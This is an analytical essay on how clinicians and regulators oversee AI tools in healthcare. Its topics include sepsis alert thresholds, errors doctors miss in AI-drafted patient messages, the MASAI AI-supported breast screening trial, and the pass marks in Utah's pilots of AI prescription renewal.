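| Health system | Threshold needed | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases excluded | Share of all sepsis cases caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
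| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

The excluded patients developed sepsis within an hour of arriving, before the results of a basic blood test were available. The score isn't reliable without that test. The last column counts these patients as missed, so a hospital that reads "60% sensitivity" may overestimate how many cases the alerts will catch.

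The thresholds differ so much that one hospital can't safely copy another's. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would get fewer alerts but catch fewer than 60% of the cases it could score. Hospitals therefore need to test the score on their own patients before choosing a threshold, which takes data and staff time.

A single threshold can also produce different error rates for different groups of patients within one hospital system. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospital stays around Boston. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for an initial evaluation, the model caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 and wrongly flagged 32% of those without sepsis. Among patients under 34, it caught only 35% of cases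 and wrongly flagged 0.8% of those without sepsis. A hospital that used the recommended threshold would accept a much higher rate of missed cases in young adults than in older patients, probably without anyone having discussed it.

### Counting alerts instead of patients

The positive predictive values in the table count each patient once, but a clinician may see several alerts about the same patient. Tuttle and colleagues found that 14.5% of flagged patients developed sepsis, or about six false alarms for each correct one. When they assessed repeated predictions during each stay and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, about 4% of positive predictions were correct, or 24 false alarms for each correct one. Wong, Currey and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that develops in the next 12 hours.

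Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by muting them for a time after the first one. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this and calculate that an eight-hour mute would substantially lower the total. But Tuttle and colleagues found that it reduced the AUROC for repeated predictions from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm early in their stay, and the mute then hides the alert that would have come at the right time.

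Muting alerts could still be worthwhile if clinicians would otherwise ignore them all, but neither study shows whether it is. The Boston hospitals ran the score without showing it to clinicians, and the four-system study did not measure whether alerts saved lives. If a score catches 60% of cases and clinicians act on only half of the correct alerts, they act on 30% of cases.

### The 39-fold overdose at UCSF

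Even a correct alert can fail to stop an extreme error. In 2013, a teenager with a rare genetic disease entered the hospital at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), for a routine colonoscopy. Staff gave the patient about 39 antibiotic pills at once instead of the correct dose of one, according to a UCSF (2015) interview with Robert Wachter, a doctor there who wrote a book about the case.

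The software's default dosing unit for children who weighed less than 40 kg was milligrams per kilogram of body weight, according to EyeWorld, an eye-care magazine. The intended dose was in milligrams. Because the wrong unit was selected, the software multiplied the dose by the patient's weight, which turned one pill into 38½.

The software displayed a pop-up alert about the overdose, but a clinician with dozens of other tasks dismissed it. MDedge, a medical news site, reports that every doctor, pharmacist and nurse involved then carried out the order, and that they discovered the mistake only when the patient complained of anxiety, confusion and numbness. Hours after taking the pills, the patient had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but survived.

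The nurse who gave the pills later told Wachter that she had thought "what a good kid he is to take all of these pills". She realised in hindsight that this made no sense, according to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016).

Several layers of checking should make such an error very unlikely if each person checks independently. Three independent checkers who each miss 30% of errors would let only 2.7% get past all of them. But a pharmacist who sees that a doctor has approved an order, or a nurse who sees that a pharmacist has filled it, has reason to assume it is right. They then tend to miss the same errors, and the share that gets past all three can be much closer to 30%.

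Neither one case nor a hospital's average override rate can show how often clinicians dismiss alerts about dangerous doses. Similarly, an approval rate can't show how many dangerous commands developers catch.

### When a hospital makes an alert hard to override

A hospital could respond by not letting clinicians override an alert. Two teaching hospitals in Philadelphia tried something close to that in a randomised trial that began in August 2006. The trial tested an alert about prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the type of antibiotic in the UCSF case. Taking the two drugs together can cause dangerous bleeding.

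The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians to one of two groups. One group saw an ordinary warning that they could easily dismiss. The other saw a "nearly hard stop", which required them to call the pharmacy to go ahead with the order, according to HCPLive, a medical news site.

The stricter alert was much more effective at changing prescriptions. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57.2% of the 194 strict alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 ordinary ones. But the university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients in the strict group had to wait for drugs they needed promptly, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, said none of them was harmed.

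If the strict group had responded like the other group, clinicians would have dropped the order after about 26 of the 194 alerts instead of 111. The stricter alert therefore prevented about 85 further orders and delayed four treatments, or one delay for every 21 orders prevented. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how often the two drugs would have caused serious bleeding in those patients and how dangerous the delays were. The trial was too small and too short to establish either.

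The result is a reason not to make every alert mandatory, because some patients need a drug combination that is dangerous for most people. A hospital can instead reserve mandatory stops for the few alerts that are almost always right. Hardly any patient needs 39 times the usual dose of an antibiotic, so requiring a phone call would have been a small burden on UCSF and could have prevented the overdose.

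### Clinicians checking AI-written text

Clinicians now also have the more usual task of reviewing text that AI has written. Many US health systems use AI to draft replies to messages that patients send through an online portal. A doctor is supposed to read and correct each draft before sending it.

Biro and colleagues tested how well this works in a 2025 simulation with 20 primary care doctors. Each doctor reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the errors, according to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one doctor addressed all four.

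Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug. Only five of the 20 doctors flagged the fourth error.

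At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, but no more than 45% sent any given faulty draft unedited. So for every error, at least 20% of the doctors edited the draft but left the error in. A health system that counts edited drafts as evidence of careful review would overestimate how many errors its doctors catch.

In the survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts, and 75% considered them safe to use. They had little reason to doubt the drafts, since most were fine and nobody had told them which errors they had missed. In real use, doctors also don't learn which errors they missed unless somebody audits the messages they send.

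The simulation was small and the patients were fictitious, so doctors may take more care when a real child is ill. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, so the prevalence effect was probably weaker than it would be in real use. If 2% of drafts were wrong and doctors still missed two thirds of the errors, about 133 faulty replies would reach patients for every 10,000 sent. The simulation also doesn't show how many errors doctors make when they write replies themselves, which a health system would need to know before deciding that the drafts make patients less safe.

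Four in five doctors said the drafts reduced their mental workload, but some of that relief may come from checking less. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which reports on a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, warns that fixing the mistakes they find can take up doctors' time. A health system that buys the software to save time therefore has a reason not to examine closely how quickly doctors approve the drafts.

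Doctors did better on one error in a test of AI-drafted discharge notes for emergency patients. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports that an audit of 50 drafts found six omissions and one invented passage, which described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six doctors removed the passage, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. A single error is weak evidence of how often doctors catch errors in general, and this one was also easier to check. A doctor can compare a listed procedure with the patient's record, but to notice that a draft has missed diabetic ketoacidosis, the doctor has to work out the diagnosis again from the patient's symptoms.

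## Breast screening with one reader or two

Few of the studies of hospital alerts could show how much harm clinicians missed. In breast screening, Swedish researchers used an AI score to decide how many radiologists would read each scan, then counted the women diagnosed with cancer after an all-clear.

European guidelines recommend *double reading*, in which two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). They can discuss difficult cases at a consensus meeting before deciding whether to recall a woman for more tests. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, the second radiologist reads about 2,300 mammograms for each extra cancer found, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

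### How the AI score sorted the scans

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial enrolled women at four sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI. Only 172 of the women who came for screening declined to take part.

In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10:

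1. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9.
2. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, about 7% of the total.
3. For scores of 8 to 10, radiologists first read the scan unaided and then turned on marks that highlighted suspicious areas.
4. The system also flagged roughly the riskiest 1%. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

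A radiologist therefore read every scan and made every decision. Radiologists often disagreed with the AI, recalling only 38.9% of the women it placed in the riskiest group.

Radiologists could see the score as they read. Because of the prevalence effect, the researchers expected a high score to make readers more alert and a low one to make them raise fewer false alarms. The trial tested the scores, the marks and the reduced reading together, so its results don't show what would happen if a programme only dropped the second reader.

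### What screening found

The first check came after about 80,000 women had enrolled. The researchers could have stopped the trial if AI-supported screening was finding only three cancers per 1,000 women instead of the usual five. At that rate, radiologists would have found about 80 fewer cancers among the 40,000 women in the AI group. They found 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 in the other group, and the trial continued.

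Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the results for all the women:

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. Vejborg (2026) estimates in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* that examining one recalled woman takes as much work as 30 to 50 single readings. On that estimate, the 83 extra recalls cancelled out 5–9% of the time saved.

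Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers doesn't prove that radiologists missed fewer dangerous ones. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of the increase was in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. None of the increase was in low-grade in situ cancers, the type most likely to be harmless.

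### Why interval cancers measure the misses

Women whose scans look normal usually have no further tests, so nobody knows at the time which all-clears were wrong. An *interval cancer* is a cancer that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Finding more harmless cancers at screening doesn't reduce the number of interval cancers, so that number is a better measure of missed cancers than the number found at screening.

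However, many interval cancers do not result from reading errors. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 31%. The other tumours may have grown quickly after the scan or been impossible to see on a mammogram. Random assignment should give both groups in a trial similar numbers of these unavoidable cases, so a large difference in interval cancers between the groups would suggest a difference in how radiologists read the scans.

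The measure also leaves out slow-growing cancers that radiologists miss in one screening round and find in the next. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that the team plans to study the next round. The team is also reviewing which of the interval cancers were visible on the original scans.

Interval cancers take a long time to count. After the last woman enrolled in December 2022, the researchers waited two years for cancers to appear and another six months for the cancer registry to record them. They published the result in January 2026, almost five years after the first woman enrolled. A screening programme that sets its threshold too high could miss cancers for years before anyone could tell from the figures.

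### The 20% margin

MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, taking into account the work that AI would save. To pass, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates, with AI versus without, had to be below 1.2.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. According to Lund University, there were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening met the trial's criterion for non-inferiority.

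The trial passed narrowly. By a standard approximation that reproduces the published confidence interval, 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82 would have raised the upper limit to 1.21, and the trial would have failed. If both groups had had 93, the upper limit would have been about 1.33, so even with more than 100,000 women, the trial passed only because the AI group had fewer interval cancers than the other group.

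The result doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although news reports often mention a 12% reduction. A difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41), and the data are compatible with an 18% increase.

The evidence that AI improved sensitivity is stronger. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it (p = 0.031). But sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so it also rises when screening finds more harmless cancers. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

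The margin is an error tolerance. With 93 interval cancers in the standard group, it allows about 19 more in exchange for roughly 48,000 fewer readings. That is one extra interval cancer for every 2,600 readings saved, which would take about 52 hours at the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume.

The 20% margin is also more generous than it sounds. If 31% of interval cancers are visible on the earlier scan, as in the Swiss study, about 29 of the 93 were reading errors. Another 19 would increase those errors by about two thirds. The staff surveyed in Copenhagen wanted AI to make fewer errors than people, but this margin allowed AI-supported screening to do somewhat worse than standard screening.

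### What a different cut-off would change

Lång and colleagues published the number of scans and cancers at each score for the first 39,996 women in the AI group. Scans that scored 10 accounted for 208 of the 244 cancers found, those that scored 9 accounted for 23, and those that scored 8 accounted for seven. The 30,464 scans that scored 1 to 7 accounted for the other six.

The table below uses those counts to estimate the effect of other cut-offs. The estimates are illustrative because they assume that adding a second reader increases the number of cancers found by 10%, roughly as the meta-analysis suggests. They also leave out consensus meetings and assume that two people always read the 306 scans without a score.

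| Scores that get two readers | Readings | Extra cancers missed, compared with two readers for all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 79,992 | 0 |
| 8 to 10 | 49,528 | 0.6 |
| 9 and 10 | 46,389 | 1.3 |
| 10 only (MASAI) | 43,177 | 3.6 |
| None | 40,302 | 22.5 |

A second reader finds one extra cancer in about every 150 readings of scans that scored 10, about every 1,400 readings of scans that scored 9, and about every 50,000 readings of scans that scored 1 to 7. Most of the benefit of double reading therefore comes from a small share of the scans.

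The estimate for low-scoring scans may be too optimistic, because it counts only cancers that somebody found. In earlier studies of the same AI version, only 45% of interval cancers had scored 10. In MASAI, scans like the other 55% would have had a single reader. A second reader might have spotted some of those cancers, though many were probably not visible on the scans.

A programme could avoid far more readings by leaving low-scoring scans unread. If nobody had read the scans that scored 1 to 7, the number of readings would have fallen from 43,177 to 12,713, and screening would have missed the six cancers in that group, 2.5% of all those found. In Norwegian data, the lowest-scoring 70% of scans contained 1.8% of the cancers found at screening (*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*).

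### Routine use around Copenhagen

The Capital Region of Denmark began using Transpara in routine screening in November 2021. Vejborg, who heads the programme, says the main goal was to reduce radiologists' workload while keeping quality stable. At first, one radiologist read the scans that scored up to 5, and two read the rest. In May 2022, the region raised the limit for single reading to 7, which was still more cautious than MASAI's limit of 9.

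In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues compared about 60,000 women screened before AI was introduced with 58,000 screened in the 11 months after. The number of readings fell by 33.5% and the false-positive rate fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, while the share of women found to have cancer rose from 0.70% to 0.82%.

The comparison was not randomised. The typical gap since a woman's previous screening was about five months longer in the AI period, which gave cancers more time to grow. The longer gap probably doesn't explain the whole increase in detection, because among women screened after a gap of 2.33 to 2.66 years, the detection rate was 0.96% with AI and 0.64% before it.

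The results for interval cancers are less favourable. In a later analysis of 270,974 women, Lauritzen reports that interval cancers fell from 30.3% to 26.7% of all cancers. The share fell because radiologists found more cancers at screening, 7.8 per 1,000 women instead of 6.5. On those figures, there were about 2.8 interval cancers per 1,000 women in both periods. The programme still reduced readings by 36% without an apparent rise in interval cancers.

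The single reader also catches cancers the AI can't. By the end of 2022, radiologists had found 14 cancers in 53,438 low-risk scans. All 14 were new or had changed since each woman's previous scan, according to Vejborg, and the AI had no earlier scans for comparison.

Before introducing AI, researchers working with the programme simulated screening without radiologists, using scans from 114,421 women. When they set the AI to match the radiologists' sensitivity, it produced 5,825 false positives, compared with the radiologists' 2,107. If each recall takes as much work as 30 to 50 readings, the extra false positives would have used up between half and four fifths of the reading time saved.

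### Whether the result holds elsewhere

Lång and colleagues describe the use of a single Swedish centre as their main limitation. Its recall rate was low by international standards, so the effect on false positives could differ in a country that recalls more women. The trial's strengths were that it had no exclusion criteria and closely resembled ordinary screening. England is now running a much larger trial, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

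The radiologists were also experienced. Of the 16 who took part, 14 had more than five years' experience, and only those with more than two years could read scans alone. The researchers doubt that this rule affected the comparison between the groups, since it excluded only one person. They accept that less experienced readers might do worse, and they also think programmes will probably need to reconsider who is qualified to read alone.

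The trial tested only one AI product, with mammography machines from one manufacturer. Lång and colleagues expect differences between AI systems to matter less than differences between radiologists. However, a threshold chosen using one set of data may not suit another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's system at 12 British sites, where its results did not affect care. The live data differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold needed resetting.

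Suppliers also update their products. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%. With MASAI's cut-off, the update would send more of the cancers that radiologists already find to two readers, without sending more of the cancers they miss.

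The MASAI team is storing the trial's mammograms so that it can run updated versions of the AI on them and compare the scores with what happened to the women. It also says that any programme using AI needs to monitor the system's performance. Rerunning the scans will show how a new version would sort them, but not how carefully radiologists would read the ones it scored as low risk. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could lead radiologists to rely too much on AI over time.

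## Utah's staged review of AI prescription renewals

Unlike the Swedish trial, which fixed the amount of reading in advance, Utah adjusts the amount of review based on results. Doctors check every prescription renewal an AI recommends until they have agreed with it often enough, then check fewer.

A renewal lets a patient continue a drug that a clinician has already prescribed. A licensed clinician normally has to authorise it, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend state rules for a company while it collects data. Doctronic's AI was the first to renew prescriptions under such a suspension, starting in January 2026. Legion Health, an online psychiatric clinic, is the second company, according to Constantin's *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* (2026). The US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't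 plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

### The pass marks in Legion's agreement

Legion's AI may renew drugs such as common antidepressants for patients who are stable on them. It can't start a new drug, change a dose, or renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human.

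The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy summarises the review that Legion has agreed to:

| Requests | When a doctor checks them | Agreement required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 250 | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy | Over 98% |
| Next 1,000 | Afterwards | Over 99% |
| Later requests | Monthly random samples | No figure given |

Few buyers or regulators write down a tolerance this exactly, so it is possible to calculate what the rule would let through. Over 98% of 250 allows four disagreements, because five would be exactly 98%. Over 99% of 1,000 allows nine. If doctors would disagree with a share p of the AI's decisions in the long run, and the requests are independent, the chance of passing the 250-request check is:

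sum over k = 0 to 4 of C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 250 requests the doctors disagree with. The same formula with 1,000 requests and nine disagreements gives the chance of passing the next check:

| True disagreement rate | Passes the first 250 | Passes the next 1,000 | Passes both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |
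| 1% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 2% | 44% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 4% | 3% | almost never | almost never |

A system with a true disagreement rate of 2%, just too high to meet the standard, passes the 250-request check about 44% of the time. The 1,000-request check would then almost certainly stop it, but only after about 20 patients had received renewals that a doctor disagreed with. Together, the two checks distinguish a system with a 0.5% disagreement rate from one with a 2% rate well.

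The checks would be much weaker if a company could retry after failing. With three attempts at the 250-request check, each on new patients, the 2% system would pass at least once 82% of the time. The state's summary doesn't specify what happens after a failed attempt.

### What 1,250 checks can miss

The checks have little chance of detecting a rare, dangerous failure. If the AI makes a harmful mistake once in every 10,000 renewals, the chance that none occurs in 1,250 cases is 0.9999¹²⁵⁰, or about 88%. Even if all 1,250 cases were free of harmful mistakes, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound on the true rate of about one in 417.

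A harmful mistake would count as one disagreement. If the AI renewed an antidepressant for a patient with clear signs of mania, which some antidepressants can make worse, the doctor would stop the prescription, but the AI could still pass with 99.6% agreement on its first 250 requests. In the colonoscopy chatbot trial, by contrast, a single critical error suspends the affected part of the chatbot. Utah can intervene at any time, so it might halt Legion's pilot after a serious mistake, but the pass marks don't require it to.

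Nobody has yet used these pass marks to decide anything. Constantin reports that Legion had not launched its pilot by 2 December 2026 but planned to by the end of the year.

### Doctronic's agreement

Doctronic's AI covers about 190 common drugs for conditions such as asthma, high blood pressure and depression. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that holds prescription records, and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent changes in health. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or sends the request to a doctor.

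The review plan is in Schedule B of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal decision before the pharmacy receives it.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. The company also analyses escalated cases every quarter and reviews the system's overall performance every year.

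Under the signed agreement, doctors review everything in phase two, which covers the 1,000 patients after the first 250. Press accounts describe far less checking of those patients. Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication and a random 10% after that. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the 10% sample would start in phase two.

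The number of cases reviewed is similar to Legion's, but Doctronic's agreement sets no numerical threshold for moving to the next phase, so the state has to judge whether the AI is safe enough. The company has to measure how often doctors agree with the AI, and later how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor and how satisfied customers are.

That lets officials treat one dangerous mistake as more important than ten trivial ones. It also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether officials have lowered the standard.

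In phase three, a dangerous renewal has only a 5–10% chance of being in the monthly sample. The agreement also requires Doctronic to report any harm it learns of, but a patient who has a bad reaction may go to a hospital that never contacts the company.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results for the pilot's first five months, when doctors were still checking everything. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

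A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases. Agreement rose to 97% when recommendations accepted by either doctor were counted as appropriate. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of requests, and doctors judged 31% of those escalations overly cautious.

In every 1,000 requests, these rates mean:

- The AI recommends 720 renewals. The first doctor wants more information on about 65 of them, and neither doctor accepts about 22.
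- The AI escalates 280 requests, about 87 of them unnecessarily.

If doctors stopped checking in advance, between 22 and 65 patients per 1,000 requests would get a renewal that a doctor would have held back. Most of these renewals would probably do no harm, because a doctor who asks for a blood test often finds that the result is normal.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small. If the AI had handled 250 requests, it would have recommended about 180 renewals, and the true agreement rate could plausibly be between 86% and 94%.

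The 91% is also well below the figure Doctronic gave in January, when it said its AI matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. That number comes from a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis was the same in 81%. The study, which company staff helped write, didn't test renewals.

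The state welcomed the AI's caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. But Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. If that turned all 87 unnecessary escalations and a tenth of the 193 justified ones into renewals, the number of renewals that neither doctor would accept could rise from 22 to about 41 per 1,000 requests. If the company made that change after phase one, patients would be using a less cautious system than the one doctors had tested.

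### What counts as agreement

The same five months of data give very different agreement rates, depending on the definition:

| What counts as agreement | Rate | Disagreements expected in 250 cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First doctor accepts the AI's decision to renew or escalate | 85% | 38 |
| First doctor accepts the recommended renewal | 91% | 22 or 23 |
| Either of two doctors accepts the recommended renewal | 97% | 7 or 8 |

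Doctronic doesn't have to meet Legion's pass marks, and it would probably have failed the 98% mark under all three definitions. Under the most lenient definition, a system with a true rate of 97% would pass about 13% of the time.

Another possible definition counts only disagreements that could seriously harm someone. About three months into the pilot, the state's AI office reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* update that none of the disagreements carried more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. By that standard, the AI had 100% agreement. Doctronic produced the analyses using a published method for rating medical risk.

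News coverage added to the confusion. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gave only the 97% figure and called the results "very reasonable", while TechTarget gave only the 91% figure.

The 97% is the least informative figure, because a second opinion could only raise it. The second doctor apparently reviewed only the cases where the first had objected. If two doctors each objected to a random 9% of renewals, at least one would approve 99.2% of them (1 − 0.09²), but both would approve only 82.8% (0.91²). A rule that accepts either doctor's approval would therefore make the AI look nearly perfect, even though the objections were random.

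The second doctor also objected in about a third of the disputed cases, far more than 9%, so the objections in the pilot don't seem to have been random. Some of the AI's recommendations probably lacked information that a careful doctor would want.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation to the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The comparison is sensible, but it creates a problem for a fixed pass mark. If doctors object to 9% of one another's renewals, a doctor in the AI's place would almost never get four or fewer objections in 250 requests. A company in that position could make its AI safer by limiting it to easier cases, or it could adopt a looser definition of agreement without making the AI any safer. Legion's shorter list of drugs may make agreement easier to reach, but the state's summary doesn't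 define agreement.

### When the doctor and the AI are both wrong

Even a strict definition of agreement doesn't measure whether a renewal was right. Doctronic's reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If the patient forgot to mention something and the AI didn't ask about it, the doctor might not know about it either.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that Surescripts may list a prescription as active after a hospital has stopped the drug, and that it doesn't reliably include recent kidney tests, a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder or a pregnancy. The AI and the doctor could both approve a renewal in such a case, and the pilot would record it as agreement.

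The doctor may also miss a problem that is visible in the record. In the simulation of AI-drafted messages to patients, doctors missed two thirds of the errors. If Doctronic's or Legion's reviewers did the same, and never objected to a sound renewal, they would disagree with an AI that was wrong 6% of the time on only 2% of requests, and it would have a 44% chance of passing Legion's 250-request check. Reviewers who work for the company also have a reason to agree, because their employer can't expand the service until they do. I know of no evidence that Doctronic's doctors were lenient, and the 9% objection rate suggests they weren't simply approving everything.

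The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, made a similar criticism in June. It wrote that agreement rates alone don't establish that the AI is safe to use independently, and it wants independent studies of whether the AI misses clinically important problems as well as whether it agrees with doctors. One way to test for missed problems would be to plant some requests with known problems, as the coding and translation researchers planted errors.

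### The licensing board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's pilot. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at each refill, because the dose may need to change or a new side effect or drug interaction may have appeared. Without that reassessment, a patient might spend months or years on an outdated treatment. They also objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use.

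State officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), they pointed out that a licensed doctor still approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and that the state could change or cancel it if the AI missed safety benchmarks.

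This is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but it doesn't settle whether the later phases would be safe, because the officials' main defence of the pilot was a check that the pilot is designed to remove. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected in May that such pilots turn human review from a continuous process into an occasional one. The officials referred to safety benchmarks, but the agreement doesn't set a minimum agreement rate or a maximum rate of harm.

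The critics got some changes. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about particular drugs, and in May the AI office proposed removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. It also proposed that patients on certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each refill, see a doctor after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. The presentation to the board later listed one drug as removed.

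People who knew which drugs were dangerous raised these concerns after reading the list. The agreement rate could have revealed the problem with flecainide only if a patient at risk from it happened to be among the first few hundred. For rare, severe harm, carefully reviewing what the AI is allowed to do can reveal more than counting its disagreements with doctors.

The AI office also found that Doctronic's public terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. If those terms had held up in court, the company could have paid much less than a patient lost from a serious mistake, so it had less reason to pay for checking. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. Mello (2026), in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, had described safeguards in the pilot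 but, according to TechTarget, also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries.

### The case for access

Reviewing every renewal has drawbacks for patients too. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment, according to the AI office's memorandum. Someone who runs out of blood-pressure pills in the meantime may go without. The office cites an estimate that links not taking medication as prescribed to about 125,000 US deaths a year.

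The office also argues that ordinary renewals receive less scrutiny than critics suppose. Doctors covering for a colleague often approve refills from a queue without looking closely at recent tests. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's permission. Requiring the AI to have a patient's full medical record would therefore hold it to a standard that several existing services don't meet.

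I think the best argument for the pilot is that the alternative to an AI renewal may be a hurried human one or none at all. But the office concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. The AI also mostly handles long-term conditions, where a patient's history matters most. The office decided not to require full records. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and note why they decline.

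The figure of 125,000 deaths also doesn't show how many deaths the AI could prevent, because people stop taking drugs for many reasons, including side effects and cost. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription. About three months into the pilot, the state said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

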